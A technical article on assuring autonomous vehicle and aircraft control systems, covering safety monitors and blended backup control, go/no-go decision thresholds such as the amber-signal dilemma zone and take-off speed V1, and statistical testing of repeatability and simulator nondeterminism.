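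The monitor, switch and backup need a higher level of assurance than the complex function, according to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023). The paper warns that the monitor may itself need complex software, possibly based on machine learning, if it has to make decisions under uncertainty. Assuring the monitor would then be at least as hard as assuring the function it supervises. This problem arises for a monitor that has to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road, but not for one that compares an aircraft's height with a terrain map.

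### Flight tests

The US Air Force's F-16s already carry an automatic system of this kind. It takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, performs a recovery manoeuvre and then hands control back. F3269 describes the pilot as the unassured function in such systems. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests of the approach on small drones, in which the safety software ran independently of the unassured autopilot.

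*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a test aircraft that used a neural network to plan how to avoid another aircraft. Monitoring software predicted where the network's plan and a backup plan would lead, then selected one of them. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network, but Cofer gives no numerical results. In related work, a mathematical analysis of a collision-avoidance network showed that it did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

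Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report much more detailed results from a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. It simulates what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. The closest that this simulated flight comes to a limit gives a safety margin, h. Guardrails then blends the two sets of commands instead of switching between them:

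command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. As h falls to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over. The constant β determines how early this happens. The blend has no switching threshold. Singletary and colleagues cite a proof that it is locally Lipschitz continuous in the aircraft's state if the commands it combines are.

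Guardrails completed all 14 tests during five flights in September 2024. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between its 18,700 ft floor and 22,700 ft ceiling while the pilot tried to push through both. The g-force went outside its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than in the model. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. The researchers suggest that limits on its pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air could help prevent this.

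These flights show that the method can work on a full-size jet, but not how reliable it is. If the 14 tests were independent and equally difficult, 14 successes would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of failure per test is below about 19 per cent. The flights also did not test the method on software whose behaviour varies, because the supervised controller was a person.

### Hidden failures, missing limits and needless interventions

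Critics of outcome-based evidence object that averages can hide rare failures. If a software fault kills someone once in 500 million miles on average, a fleet that has driven 271 million miles has a 58 per cent chance of not yet having had such a death. Waymo could not have used any accident rate to foresee the problem with the towed pickup in Phoenix before the first car hit it.

Supporters reply that accident rates are only one part of a safety case. Developers also have to look for hazards in advance and test rare situations in simulation. Near misses can add evidence because they are more common than collisions. Koopman and colleagues describe research at Volvo that uses near misses to estimate how often collisions will occur. Repeatability does not reveal rare faults either. The objection therefore rules out relying on accident rates alone, but safety cases can still include them.

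A different weakness is that a monitor enforces only the limits its designers gave it. Guardrails protected the F-16's altitude but not its speed. Hawkins and colleagues consider defining these limits correctly one of the biggest challenges in using monitors. They also want the monitor to be independent of the components it checks, but allow it to use the same inputs. If a shared camera does not detect a pedestrian, neither the main controller nor the monitor will brake. Separate sensors would reduce this risk, and designers can add limits as they discover new hazards. But limits can conflict, for instance if one restricts sudden braking to protect the car behind and another requires it to protect a pedestrian ahead.

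Monitors can also create hazards by intervening when nothing is wrong. If a monitor checks for danger ten times a second and one check in a million gives a false alarm, a car will brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 500 cars on the road, that is about 18 times an hour, sometimes with a lorry close behind. A monitor may also switch back and forth near its threshold. F3269 requires designers to prevent harmful jolts during switching, and recommends that they set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent frequent switching. Hysteresis can help prevent frequent switching.

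Blending the commands avoids an abrupt switch, but the aircraft can still oscillate. When the F-16's pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Giving the pilot less control near the limit would have reduced this motion, but the researchers thought preserving the pilot's authority was more important. Blending can also be dangerous when each command is safe on its own but a mix of them is not. If the main controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the average of the two leads straight into it. A car at an amber signal has the same problem, so its monitor has to choose between stopping and continuing while both are still possible.

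## Go/no-go decisions and points of no return

A car at an amber signal must switch from continuing to stopping at some distance from the line, and no design can make that switch gradual. To prove this by repeated halving, suppose the car always continues if it is 0 m from the line when the light changes, and always stops if it is 100 m away. At 50 m it must either continue or stop. If it stops, the switch lies between 0 and 50 m, and if it continues, between 50 and 100 m. After 20 halvings, two distances less than 0.1 mm apart lead to opposite decisions.

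In general, a continuous function from a connected set of inputs to two separate outputs must be constant. A set is connected if no gap splits it into two parts. All distances from 0 to 100 m form a connected set, and so do all combinations of distance and speed within given ranges. With two inputs, the switch happens along a boundary line instead of at a point, but any path from a "continue" input to a "stop" input must still cross it. A repeatable rule that never jumps must therefore either always stop or always continue.

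The theorem doesn't cover inputs with widely separated values, such as a lever that is either up or down. Digital sensors also have gaps between their readings, but some neighbouring readings must still produce opposite decisions. For a range sensor that reports whole centimetres, this violates any sensitivity limit that covers input changes of one centimetre.

### Buridan's Principle

A physical machine needs time to settle on one option, unlike a mathematical function, which can jump instantly. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that no machine can always choose between separate options within a fixed time if its input varies continuously. The name comes from the story of an ass that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

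The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and A(t, x) is the ass's position at time t if it starts at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A(t, 0) = 0 and A(t, 1) = 1. If the laws of physics make A vary continuously with x, some starting points must leave the ass between the bales at time t. This is true for every t, including times long enough for the ass to starve. Lamport applies the same reasoning to a driver at an unguarded railway crossing. The driver crosses if he arrives long before the train and waits if he arrives after it. Some arrival times in between must leave the car on the track when the train comes.

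Lamport argues that a driver can't escape the problem by stopping when undecided, which is the usual objection, because the driver must first decide whether the case is undecided. That is another choice between two options based on a continuous input. Noise can prevent anyone from causing indecision deliberately, but it doesn't make accidental indecision less likely. Vibration will soon tip a ball that someone has balanced on a knife edge, but if the ball lands there at random, vibration is as likely to keep it balanced as to knock it off.

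A flip-flop, the circuit that stores one bit, has two stable states, but it has to pass between them, and some inputs leave it partway. If 0 volts represents a 0 and 5 volts a 1, it may hover at 2.5 volts, which some of the circuits connected to it will read as a 0 and others as a 1. Computer designers in the 1970s objected that continuity did not apply to a circuit with only two stable states, and Lamport recalls on a Microsoft page that it was very difficult to convince them otherwise.

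The objection from quantum mechanics is harder to settle. Measuring an electron's spin gives only "up" or "down", so a device based on this measurement might seem to decide in a fixed time. Lamport analysed one such device and found that the electron had some chance of passing between the two detectors, but he offered no general proof.

Lamport also accepts that no experiment can show that a decision takes unbounded time. In practice, the principle means that a decision will occasionally take much longer than usual. A purpose-built test circuit can make a component that normally decides within a microsecond take milliseconds. Designers wait briefly before using the result, because in a good circuit the chance that the component is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If that chance halved every 0.1 nanoseconds, it would be about one in 10³⁰ after 10 nanoseconds.

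Buridan's Principle is a small problem for a car's computer. The risk arises where the computer converts a continuous signal into a number, or receives a signal that is not synchronized with its clock. Once the computer has stored the distance to the stop line as a number, it can compare that number with a threshold in a fixed time.

Software can recreate the problem on a larger scale if it waits until one option is clearly better. Suppose a car at an amber signal delays its choice until either stopping or continuing scores 10 per cent higher than the other. Near the threshold, the scores may stay close until the car reaches the junction. Lamport describes a human driver in a similar state, who starts to cross a railway, hesitates and switches several times between the brake and the accelerator. The software needs a deadline at which it takes the higher-scoring option, however small the difference,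 or a preset option if the scores are equal.

Indecision is much less dangerous if the machine can wait safely. In another of Lamport's examples, a driver approaches a tree in the middle of the road. A driver who maintains speed must choose left or right in time, and some approaches end in a crash. But a driver can always stop before the tree by slowing down according to how close the car will come to it, so indecision then causes at worst a delay.

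### The amber signal

The car at the amber signal is travelling at 15 m/s. Suppose it takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². Its stopping distance is

15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 3) = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 m

At 15 m/s, the car can cover 60 m during a 4 s amber. If continuing is safe whenever the car reaches the line before red, the car can continue safely from 60 m or less. It can stop safely from 45 m or more, so both choices are safe between 45 and 60 m. With a 2.8 s amber, the car can cover only 42 m, so neither choice is safe between 42 and 45 m, wherever the decision threshold is set.

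| Conditions at 15 m/s | Stopping is safe from | Continuing is safe up to | Between the two distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s amber, dry road (3 m/s²) | 45 m | 60 m | Both choices are safe |
| 2.8 s amber, dry road (3 m/s²) | 45 m | 42 m | Neither choice is safe |
| 4 s amber, wet road (2 m/s²) | 63.75 m | 60 m | Neither choice is safe |

Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960), in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, named the region where neither choice is safe the "dilemma zone". Their criterion for continuing was stricter, because the car had to clear the whole junction before red. For a car of length L, a junction of width w, a speed v, a reaction time t and braking b, the shortest amber without a dilemma zone is

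t + v/(2b) + (w + L)/v

If w and L add up to 20 m, the car in the example needs an amber of 0.5 + 2.5 + 1.33 = 4.33 s. An amber of 4 s would leave a dilemma zone between 40 and 45 m. Traffic engineers can lengthen the amber or, as the University of Idaho's *Intergreen Time* describes, add a period when all directions have red, so that cars past the point of no return can clear the junction.

Gazis and colleagues compared their formula with real signals. The amber was too short at 13 of the 15 approaches for which they calculated a minimum, even for a driver who reacted in 0.75 s and braked very hard. Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996) later confirmed that an amber of the recommended length eliminates the dilemma for a car travelling at the speed limit.

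A car's designers can sometimes remove the dilemma zone by changing how the car approaches the signal. If the car only has to reach the line before red, the zone disappears at any speed up to 2b(a − t), where a is the length of the amber. For the 2.8 s amber this is 13.8 m/s, so slowing by 1.2 m/s is enough. On the wet road in the table, the limit is 14 m/s. Braking at 3.3 instead of 3 m/s² would also remove the zone at the short amber, if the road and the traffic behind allowed it. Slowing down may not work if the car must clear the junction before red, because a slower car takes longer to cross. With w + L = 20 m and braking at 3 m/s², no steady speed avoids a dilemma zone when the amber is shorter than 4.15 s.

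Sensor error uses up part of the region where both choices are safe. Suppose the distance reading can be wrong by up to e metres, and the car stops whenever the reading is at least T. It may then stop from a true distance as short as T − e, or continue from one as long as T + e. With the 4 s amber on a dry road, every decision is safe if

45 + e ≤ T ≤ 60 − e

Such a T exists only if 2e is no more than 15 m. In general, the region where both choices are safe must be at least as wide as the full spread of the input error. If e is 2 m, T can be anywhere from 47 to 58 m. Errors in other inputs narrow the region further. If the speed could be anywhere from 14.5 to 15.5 m/s, stopping would be safe only from 47.8 m and continuing only up to 58 m, so the distance error could be at most 5.1 m either way.

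This calculation gives the best justification for a go/no-go exception. At a threshold of 52.5 m, a one-centimetre change in the reading still reverses the decision, but either decision is safe. This justification does not apply in a dilemma zone, so the designer has to keep the car out of that zone.

### Placing a threshold and keeping to a decision

A threshold in the middle of the safe region, at 52.5 m, protects equally against errors in both directions. Designers may want unequal margins if one mistake is worse. A car that tries to stop from 43 m can still do so by braking at 3.2 m/s², but one that continues from 62 m enters the junction on red. A threshold of 49 m would make the second mistake less likely, but would cause more stops and perhaps surprise more drivers behind.

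The car must also act on its decision in time. At 55 m from the line it can stop or continue, but if it takes more than 0.67 s to choose, it will be less than 45 m away and unable to stop with normal braking. If it chooses to stop, continuing soon becomes unsafe as well, because after 0.5 s of reaction and about 0.5 s of braking it would have to accelerate again to reach the line before red. A car that kept re-evaluating the choice could brake, then switch to continuing and enter the junction on red, even though both options were safe at first. It must therefore keep to its decision once the other option is no longer safe.

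Hysteresis is better suited to decisions that a machine can safely revisit. Suppose a delivery drone suspends its landing when the wind exceeds 12 m/s and tries again when the wind falls below 10 m/s. If its wind sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 m/s in either direction, its readings in a steady wind vary by at most 1 m/s. This is less than the 2 m/s between the thresholds, so sensor noise alone cannot make the drone switch back and forth.

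Gusts can vary by more than 2 m/s, so a designer might also set a minimum holding time. After suspending a landing, the drone could wait for at least 60 s before trying again. The decision to land should have no such holding time, because it would force the drone to keep descending even if the wind became too strong.

Machines also need a default action for when their data are doubtful. Stopping is usually a good one, and the Maritime UK code requires it when a vessel can't determine whether conditions are safe. But as Lamport's reply about the undecided driver implies, this default adds another threshold, between data that are good enough to act on and data that aren't. The right default also changes after the point of no return. If the car loses sight of the signal 15 m from the line, braking would stop it in the middle of the junction.

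### Take-off decision speed

Airliners have a well-documented point of no return. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot must either stop on the remaining runway or take off with the other engines. The speed that separates these choices is V1. US regulations, in eCFR's *Abbreviations and symbols*, define it in two ways:

- V1 is the maximum speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop, such as applying the brakes, if the aircraft is to stop within the "accelerate-stop distance".
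- V1 is also the minimum speed at which the pilot can continue after the critical engine has failed at a slightly lower speed, VEF, and still reach the required height within the take-off distance.

An aircraft can therefore stop safely up to V1 and continue safely from V1. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2011), manufacturers typically choose V1 so that the distances for stopping and continuing are equal. By the end of this distance, called the balanced field length, an aircraft with one failed engine has either stopped or climbed to 35 ft (15 ft if the runway is wet).

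An aircraft that is light for its runway has a range of speeds from which it can safely either stop or continue. This range narrows as the aircraft gets heavier, because it needs more speed to continue on fewer engines and more runway to stop. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, shows in its *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* that at the maximum weight for a balanced field, the range is a single speed, which leaves no room for error by the test for the amber signal.

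The room for error comes from cautious assumptions in the calculation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Takeoff speeds* (2012) requires V1 to allow for the speed the aircraft gains while the pilot recognises and reacts to an engine failure, and the FAA guide puts the time for this at one second or more. The published stopping distance is also typically 400 to 600 ft longer than the distance in flight tests. But the guide warns pilots not to treat these allowances as time to decide. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accelerate-stop distance* (2012) assumes the pilot's first action to stop comes at V1, so the pilot must have decided by then.

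The FAA considers the popular name "decision speed" misleading because a pilot who starts to decide at V1 will start braking above it. A heavy airliner near V1 covers 200 to 300 ft and gains 3 to 6 knots every second, so a delay of a second or two adds several hundred feet to the stopping distance.

Many runway overruns follow late rejections. By the end of 2003, Western-built jet airliners had made about 430 million take-offs, and the FAA estimates that pilots rejected one in 3,000. Of these rejected take-offs, 97 ended in an overrun accident or serious incident, and in 55 per cent of those the pilot had begun to stop after V1. In one accident, the copilot's side window opened at 4 knots above V1. The captain could have continued, but the crew rejected the take-off, and the aircraft hit a blast fence and caught fire.

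The same records suggest that continuing is usually the safer choice near V1. In about 52 per cent of the 97 cases, the aircraft could have continued and landed normally. Investigators found virtually no commercial flight in which the crew continued and the aircraft could not fly. If an engine fails a second earlier than the calculation assumes and the pilot continues, a fully loaded aircraft crosses the end of the runway at 15 to 30 ft instead of 35 ft. A pilot who brakes a second too late, however, may leave the runway at high speed. The guide therefore tells pilots not to reject a take-off after V1, however much runway seems to remain, unless they have reason to think the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly.

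*Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), a study for the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, examined 135 accidents and serious incidents in which pilots began to stop after V1. In 90 per cent, the aircraft could not stop on the runway. This figure exaggerates the danger of late rejections in general, because the study excluded those that ended without trouble. Van Es judged in hindsight that 51 per cent of the rejections from 1980 to 1993, before an industry training programme, were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those from 1994 to 2008. Another 24 per cent of the later cases were unclear.

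Pilots often made these mistakes because they could not tell whether the aircraft was still fit to fly. At Frankfurt, a burst tyre shook an aircraft so violently that its captain rejected the take-off, although the damage did not prevent flight. Hesitation also contributed. In a simulator experiment that van Es cites, airline pilots reacted faster as the aircraft's speed rose, but slowed again near V1. Lamport mentions two psychological models in which decision time grows without limit near the point where the correct answer changes. The experiment's results fit those models but don't establish why the pilots slowed down.

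Airlines reduce late decisions to stop a takeoff by narrowing the grounds for stopping as speed rises. Below a set speed, typically 80 or 100 knots, pilots should stop for any fault. Between that speed and V1, they should stop only for an engine failure or a problem that affects the aircraft's handling. Many modern aircraft also suppress minor warnings from about 80 knots until they reach 1,500 ft. An autonomous system could use the same method, so that fewer inputs can reverse its decision as the point of no return approaches.

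However, the commitment to continue a take-off after V1 can't be absolute. In March 2017, the captain of an MD-83 at Ypsilanti, Michigan, tried to raise the nose seconds after reaching V1, and the aircraft did not respond. Wind had jammed part of its elevator while it was parked, and the crew had no way to detect this before take-off. The captain rejected the take-off, and the aircraft left the runway at about 115 mph. None of the 116 people on board was seriously hurt, partly because the airport had added a 1,000 ft safety area beyond the runway. The US National Transportation Safety Board praised the decision in *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway Excursion* (2019). A machine that always continued after V1 would have kept the engines at full power on an aircraft that could not take off.

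### Reversals in collision avoidance

A decision can also become wrong because someone else acts unexpectedly. When two aircraft converge, TCAS II, a collision avoidance system on airliners, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. If one crew does the opposite, the advice to the other may become dangerous, and the system has to reverse it.

Version 7.0 of TCAS II could reverse an advisory, but not if the two aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other vertically as they converged. They can easily stay that close if one aircraft follows an advisory to descend and the other ignores its advisory to climb and also descends. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists this flaw as a contributory factor in the 2001 accident at Yaizu, Japan, and the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, Germany. The next version, 7.1, changed the reversal logic, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated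 it on more than eight million simulated encounters. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists version 7.1 among the systems mandatory in Europe.

A rejected take-off leaves the aircraft with too little runway to resume the take-off, but a pilot who has started to descend can often still climb. A decision should therefore be binding only while reversing it would be more dangerous than keeping to it. Frequent reversals would be dangerous too, because pilots need time to respond to each one.

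Lamport's analysis of aircraft also shows that a complete ban on abrupt decisions would cause collisions. For example, an aircraft that can't stop must pass a stationary balloon, and it can turn, climb or dive by any amount. If it starts far enough to one side of the balloon, or far enough above or below it, it passes on that side. In a large enough rectangle of starting positions, every point on the edges is that far away. The points where the paths from these edges pass the balloon therefore form a loop around it. If small changes in starting position never change the path abruptly, shrinking the rectangle to a point also shrinks the loop to a point. The loop must touch the balloon as it shrinks, so some starting positions lead to a collision.

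A rule that switches abruptly from "pass on the left" to "pass on the right" can keep an aircraft away from a balloon, except in the very rare cases when the physical switch takes too long to settle on one side. The go/no-go exception therefore does more than excuse an unavoidable defect. It also allows abrupt decisions when they are the safest ones available.

### When the two requirements conflict

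Hysteresis makes a machine less likely to switch back and forth, but the same reading can then lead to different decisions, as with the thermostat. At a wind speed of 11 m/s, the drone may land or wait depending on its stored decision and any holding timer, so it is repeatable only if these count as inputs.

Hysteresis also prolongs the effect of a small difference. Suppose two drones meet almost identical weather, but one measures a strongest gust of 12.01 m/s and the other 11.99 m/s. Only the first suspends its landing. They then continue to behave differently for as long as the wind stays between 10 and 12 m/s, even if all their later readings are identical.

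Randomising the decision near the threshold makes it less sensitive to small input changes but also less repeatable. If the car's chance of stopping at the amber signal rose steadily from 0 at a reading of 47 m to 1 at 58 m, a one-centimetre change in the reading would change that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But at 52.5 m, two replays of the same data would produce the same decision only half the time.

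Recording the seed of the random number generator makes the decision repeatable again, but also restores the jump. Suppose the generator draws a number u between 0 and 1, and the car stops if the reading exceeds 47 + 11u metres. If the recorded seed gives u = 0.5, the decision switches at exactly 52.5 m, so the seed only changes where the jump occurs.

| Method | Same reading again | Reading changed slightly |
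|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Same decision | Decision can reverse at the threshold |
| Hysteresis | Decision can differ unless memory counts as input | Decision can reverse at either threshold, and the effect can last |
| Random choice near the threshold | Decision can differ | Odds change slightly |
| Random choice with a known seed | Same decision if the seed counts as input | Decision can reverse at a threshold set by the seed |

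A regulator that wants both repeatability and low sensitivity to small input changes has to relax one of these requirements near the go/no-go threshold. Relaxing the limit on sensitivity is usually better than giving up repeatability by randomising the decision. If both choices are safe there, randomising adds no safety and makes an accident harder to replay. If neither choice is safe, randomising only changes which danger the car faces.

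### How far the exception should reach

A loosely worded go/no-go exception could cover so many cases that the requirement would have little effect. Lamport suggests that perception depends on discrete decisions, because people look at a continuous pattern of light and identify a chair, a table or a dog. A neural network does something similar when it labels a shape "pedestrian" or "shadow". If every label counts as a go/no-go decision, a developer could use the exception to excuse a car that stops detecting a pedestrian whenever the light changes slightly.

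Many of these labels don't need to trigger an abrupt action, because the car can slow down gradually as the network's score for "pedestrian" rises. The exception can therefore exclude any decision that has a safe intermediate action. It would still cover the decision to cross a junction, because stopping halfway is unsafe.

For the decisions that remain, a regulator could limit the exception to thresholds that the developer has declared and justified before testing. For an amber signal, the developer would name the two actions, the threshold and the largest input error, and show that both actions are safe throughout the range of that error. With a threshold of 52.5 m and an error of 2 m, the declaration would cover readings from 50.5 to 54.5 m. The car must stop at every reading above this band and continue at every reading below it. A decision function built like a hash would fail because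 it would switch between actions at many undeclared distances, which engineers could find with test sweeps.

The declaration requirement can be limited to thresholds at which the vehicle's action changes by more than the permitted amount. A comparison that selects one of two almost identical braking forces would then need no declaration. This limit addresses an objection developers might raise, that a vehicle's software contains thousands of comparisons and declaring them all would make the important ones hard to find.

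Neural networks pose a more serious difficulty. A network's boundary between "pedestrian" and "shadow" lies in a space of a million pixel values, and nobody can state it as a distance or a speed. A developer therefore cannot show that both actions are safe along that boundary, so the network would not qualify for the exception. It would have to meet the ordinary limit on sensitivity or rely on other safeguards, such as an independent monitor. Moving the final choice into conventional software would not help, because that software would still depend on the network to detect the pedestrian.

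A strict version of the exception would also exclude some decisions that engineers already accept. At an airliner's maximum weight for a balanced field, stopping and continuing are both safe at only one speed, which leaves no margin for realistic error. Regulators accept this because the calculation contains cautious assumptions and pilots seldom face the choice. Rejected take-offs are rare, and the FAA estimates that pilots begin only about 2 per cent of them above 120 knots. A developer whose region of safe choices is too narrow could offer the same kind of justification, but would need evidence of how often the vehicle will reach that region and what happens when it chooses wrongly. For a car that meets several amber signals on every journey, slowing down would be much easier than providing that justification.

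## How repeatability is tested

Engineers test repeatability by replaying recorded inputs many times from the same internal state and comparing the decisions. A thorough test has five steps:

1. List everything that has to be the same, including the software version, the seeds of random number generators and the clock time that the software reads.
2. During a drive, record the internal state at the start and every later input with its arrival time.
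3. Restore that state on the type of computer that the vehicle uses, and feed in the recording with its original timing.
4. Repeat this with the processor idle and busy, cold and hot, and after fresh restarts. A hot chip often slows down to protect itself, which can change the order in which tasks finish.
5. Compare the outputs at every step, and keep the first mismatch for diagnosis.

Recordings of close decisions are the most informative. Suppose a car stops at an amber signal if it is at least 52.5 m from the line, and its computed distance varies by a few millimetres between replays. Replaying a recording made at 90 m will produce "stop" every time, but replaying one made at 52.5 m may produce "stop" on some runs and "go" on others.

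Recording can disturb the software's timing. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, studied Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Its planning module, which chooses the car's path, typically took 220 ms to respond, and saving its inputs as it ran added 50 ms. The researchers avoided this delay by recording only the messages between Apollo's modules and working out afterwards which ones the planner had probably used for each path.

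In replays of these reconstructed inputs, the planner produced exactly the original path in 224,888 of 231,463 cases, or 97 per cent. The total was the same in all nine replays, which suggests that the other 3 per cent differed because the inputs were reconstructed wrongly, not because the planner varies. Testers should therefore compare replays with each other as well as with the original drive. If the replays match each other but not the drive, the recording is probably incomplete.

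### What counts as a match

The strictest comparison requires every bit of the output to match across replays. Testers don't have to judge how much variation matters, and they can catch variation before it changes a decision. When outputs match, the components that use them also receive identical numbers. But harmless rounding differences, such as those from running one replay on a different type of chip, also count as failures.

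Testers can instead accept outputs within a tolerance, such as 1 cm of position or 0.01 m/s² of braking. This suits outputs that vary continuously, but it does not prove that later decisions will match. Distances of 52.496 m and 52.504 m differ by less than 1 cm but lead to opposite decisions at a threshold of 52.5 m.

Comparing only the final decision, such as "stop" or "continue", comes closest to the Civil Aviation Authority's demand for the same response to the same data. However, a system may pass this test only because no recording was close enough to a threshold for the underlying variation to change the decision.

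The tolerance for counting two paths as a match can greatly change the result. When Huai and colleagues reran whole simulated drives, only 0.5 per cent of the planned paths matched the originals exactly. About 23 per cent matched within 0.1 m, 47 per cent within 0.23 m and 72 per cent within 7 m. These distances combine the gaps at all points along a path.

For a vehicle with one fixed computer design, the best standard is bit-identical output, because any mismatch is an early warning. If the software cannot meet that standard, testers can allow differences within a set tolerance and also check that the final decisions match on recordings made close to each threshold.

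### How many runs are enough

One mismatch shows that a system is not repeatable, provided that the test equipment really supplied the same data and state. No number of matches can prove that it is repeatable, but they can limit how often mismatches occur. The calculation resembles the one for accident-free miles. If each run independently has a probability p of a mismatch, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

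p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 runs produce no mismatches, the mismatch rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact form of this bound for medical trials in which no patient suffers an adverse event.

How long a repeatability test takes depends on what each run contains. Apollo's planner needs about 0.22 s for one planning step. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA averaged about 13 minutes.

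| Clean runs | Upper bound on the mismatch rate | Time to replay one planning step | Time to rerun a 13-minute scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 7 seconds | 6.5 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 66 seconds | 65 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 11 minutes | 27 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 hours | 271 days |

A bound of 1 per cent on the chance of a mismatch per decision is weak for a vehicle that decides ten times a second, because it still allows a mismatch every ten seconds on average. The bound also applies only to the recording that the engineers replayed, so they need many recordings as well as many replays.

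The runs are often not independent, because they share something that makes them succeed or fail together. In AUTOSAR's brake assistant, for example, the error rate seemed to depend mainly on when each component started. Suppose engineers start such a program ten times and replay a recording 30 times after each start. If only the start matters, they have ten independent samples instead of 300. Even if every replay matches, up to 26 per cent of starts could be bad.

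State left over from earlier runs causes a similar problem. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes it from purely random variation, to which ordinary statistics apply, and recommends running each test from exactly the same state.

Failures in different tests can also have a common cause. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry and Kapfhammer (2025) examined 810 flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged software. They found that 75 per cent belonged to clusters of tests that tended to fail together, mostly because of network problems and unstable external services. If engineers replay 300 different recordings in one session, they may therefore have far fewer than 300 independent results.

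### Provoking rare faults

Repeating a test under the same easy conditions is a poor way to find a rare timing fault. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (Leal, Silva and Teixeira, 2026) describes a test that waits one second and checks that a timer is accurate to within 10 ms. The test passed all 100 runs on an idle computer but failed six of 100 when the processor was under heavy load. The idle runs gave an upper bound of 3 per cent on the failure rate, which applied only to an idle computer.

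Load can also make a known fault much easier to find. Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, ran the tests of 52 software projects 300 times under each of several limits on processor, memory, disk and network. One test failed twice in 300 runs with four processor cores, but 80 times with a tenth of a core. Engineers would need about 450 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure at the first rate, but only ten at the second.

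Across all the projects, available resources affected the failure rate of 46.5 per cent of the flaky tests, and processor time mattered most. The other flaky tests have to be triggered in other ways. Leal and colleagues ran 137 known flaky tests 100 times with heavy load and 100 times without. They detected flakiness in 37.2 per cent of the tests with load and 35.8 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the flakiness they could reproduce came from random numbers and network connections, which processor load does not affect.

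Engineers therefore have to vary whatever could plausibly cause a mismatch between runs, such as start-up times, the number of objects that a neural network processes together, or the date. They should also run the tests on the same type of computer that the vehicle uses. When Leal and colleagues ran tests that earlier researchers had seen both pass and fail, fewer than half were flaky on their own machines.

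Changes to the scene can also provoke variation. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes a program that moves, turns and resizes obstacles in front of a simulated drone. It flies each layout nine times and favours layouts in which the drone's path varies between flights. This search finds difficult cases efficiently, but its results cannot show how often the path varies in ordinary flight. Failure rates under extreme load have the same limitation. A mismatch in either kind of test still proves that the fault exists, and engineers can then work out whether the test conditions could occur in service.

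### Whether simulators repeat

Replays use fixed recordings, so engineers also rerun whole drives in simulators, where the vehicle's actions affect what happens next. These reruns are a fair test of the vehicle's repeatability only if the simulator is also repeatable.

Chance and colleagues tested the repeatability of the driving simulator CARLA in 2021. CARLA runs on a video game engine designed for speed rather than identical results. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes at a simulated T-junction, with no self-driving software to add variation. The researchers ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times and recorded each road user's position every 0.1 s. They also ran other programs to load the processor and graphics chip by up to 95 per cent. The table gives the largest standard deviation of any road user's position at any moment.

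| Scenario | All results | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Chance and colleagues chose a 1 cm tolerance because 1 m would be too coarse to distinguish a collision from a near miss, and a tiny tolerance would reject harmless computational noise. CARLA met the 1 cm limit in every scenario only when the load was at or below 75 per cent and the researchers excluded everything after a collision. In one scenario, a car not involved in the collision began to vary between runs about five seconds afterwards.

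In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, but three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a set of 100 runs would miss the problem 74 per cent of the time. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the number of runs tenfold at a time and checking the largest deviation, because an average would hide rare ones. They also recommend changing one possible cause at a time.

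Later studies included self-driving software. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 short CARLA scenarios ten times each and counted safety violations such as collisions. The counts changed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6 per cent), and 46 of these had at least three different outcomes. In one scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes accelerated ahead and cut in, causing a severe crash. In other runs, it was still behind when it cut in, and the self-driving car recovered from a lighter collision.

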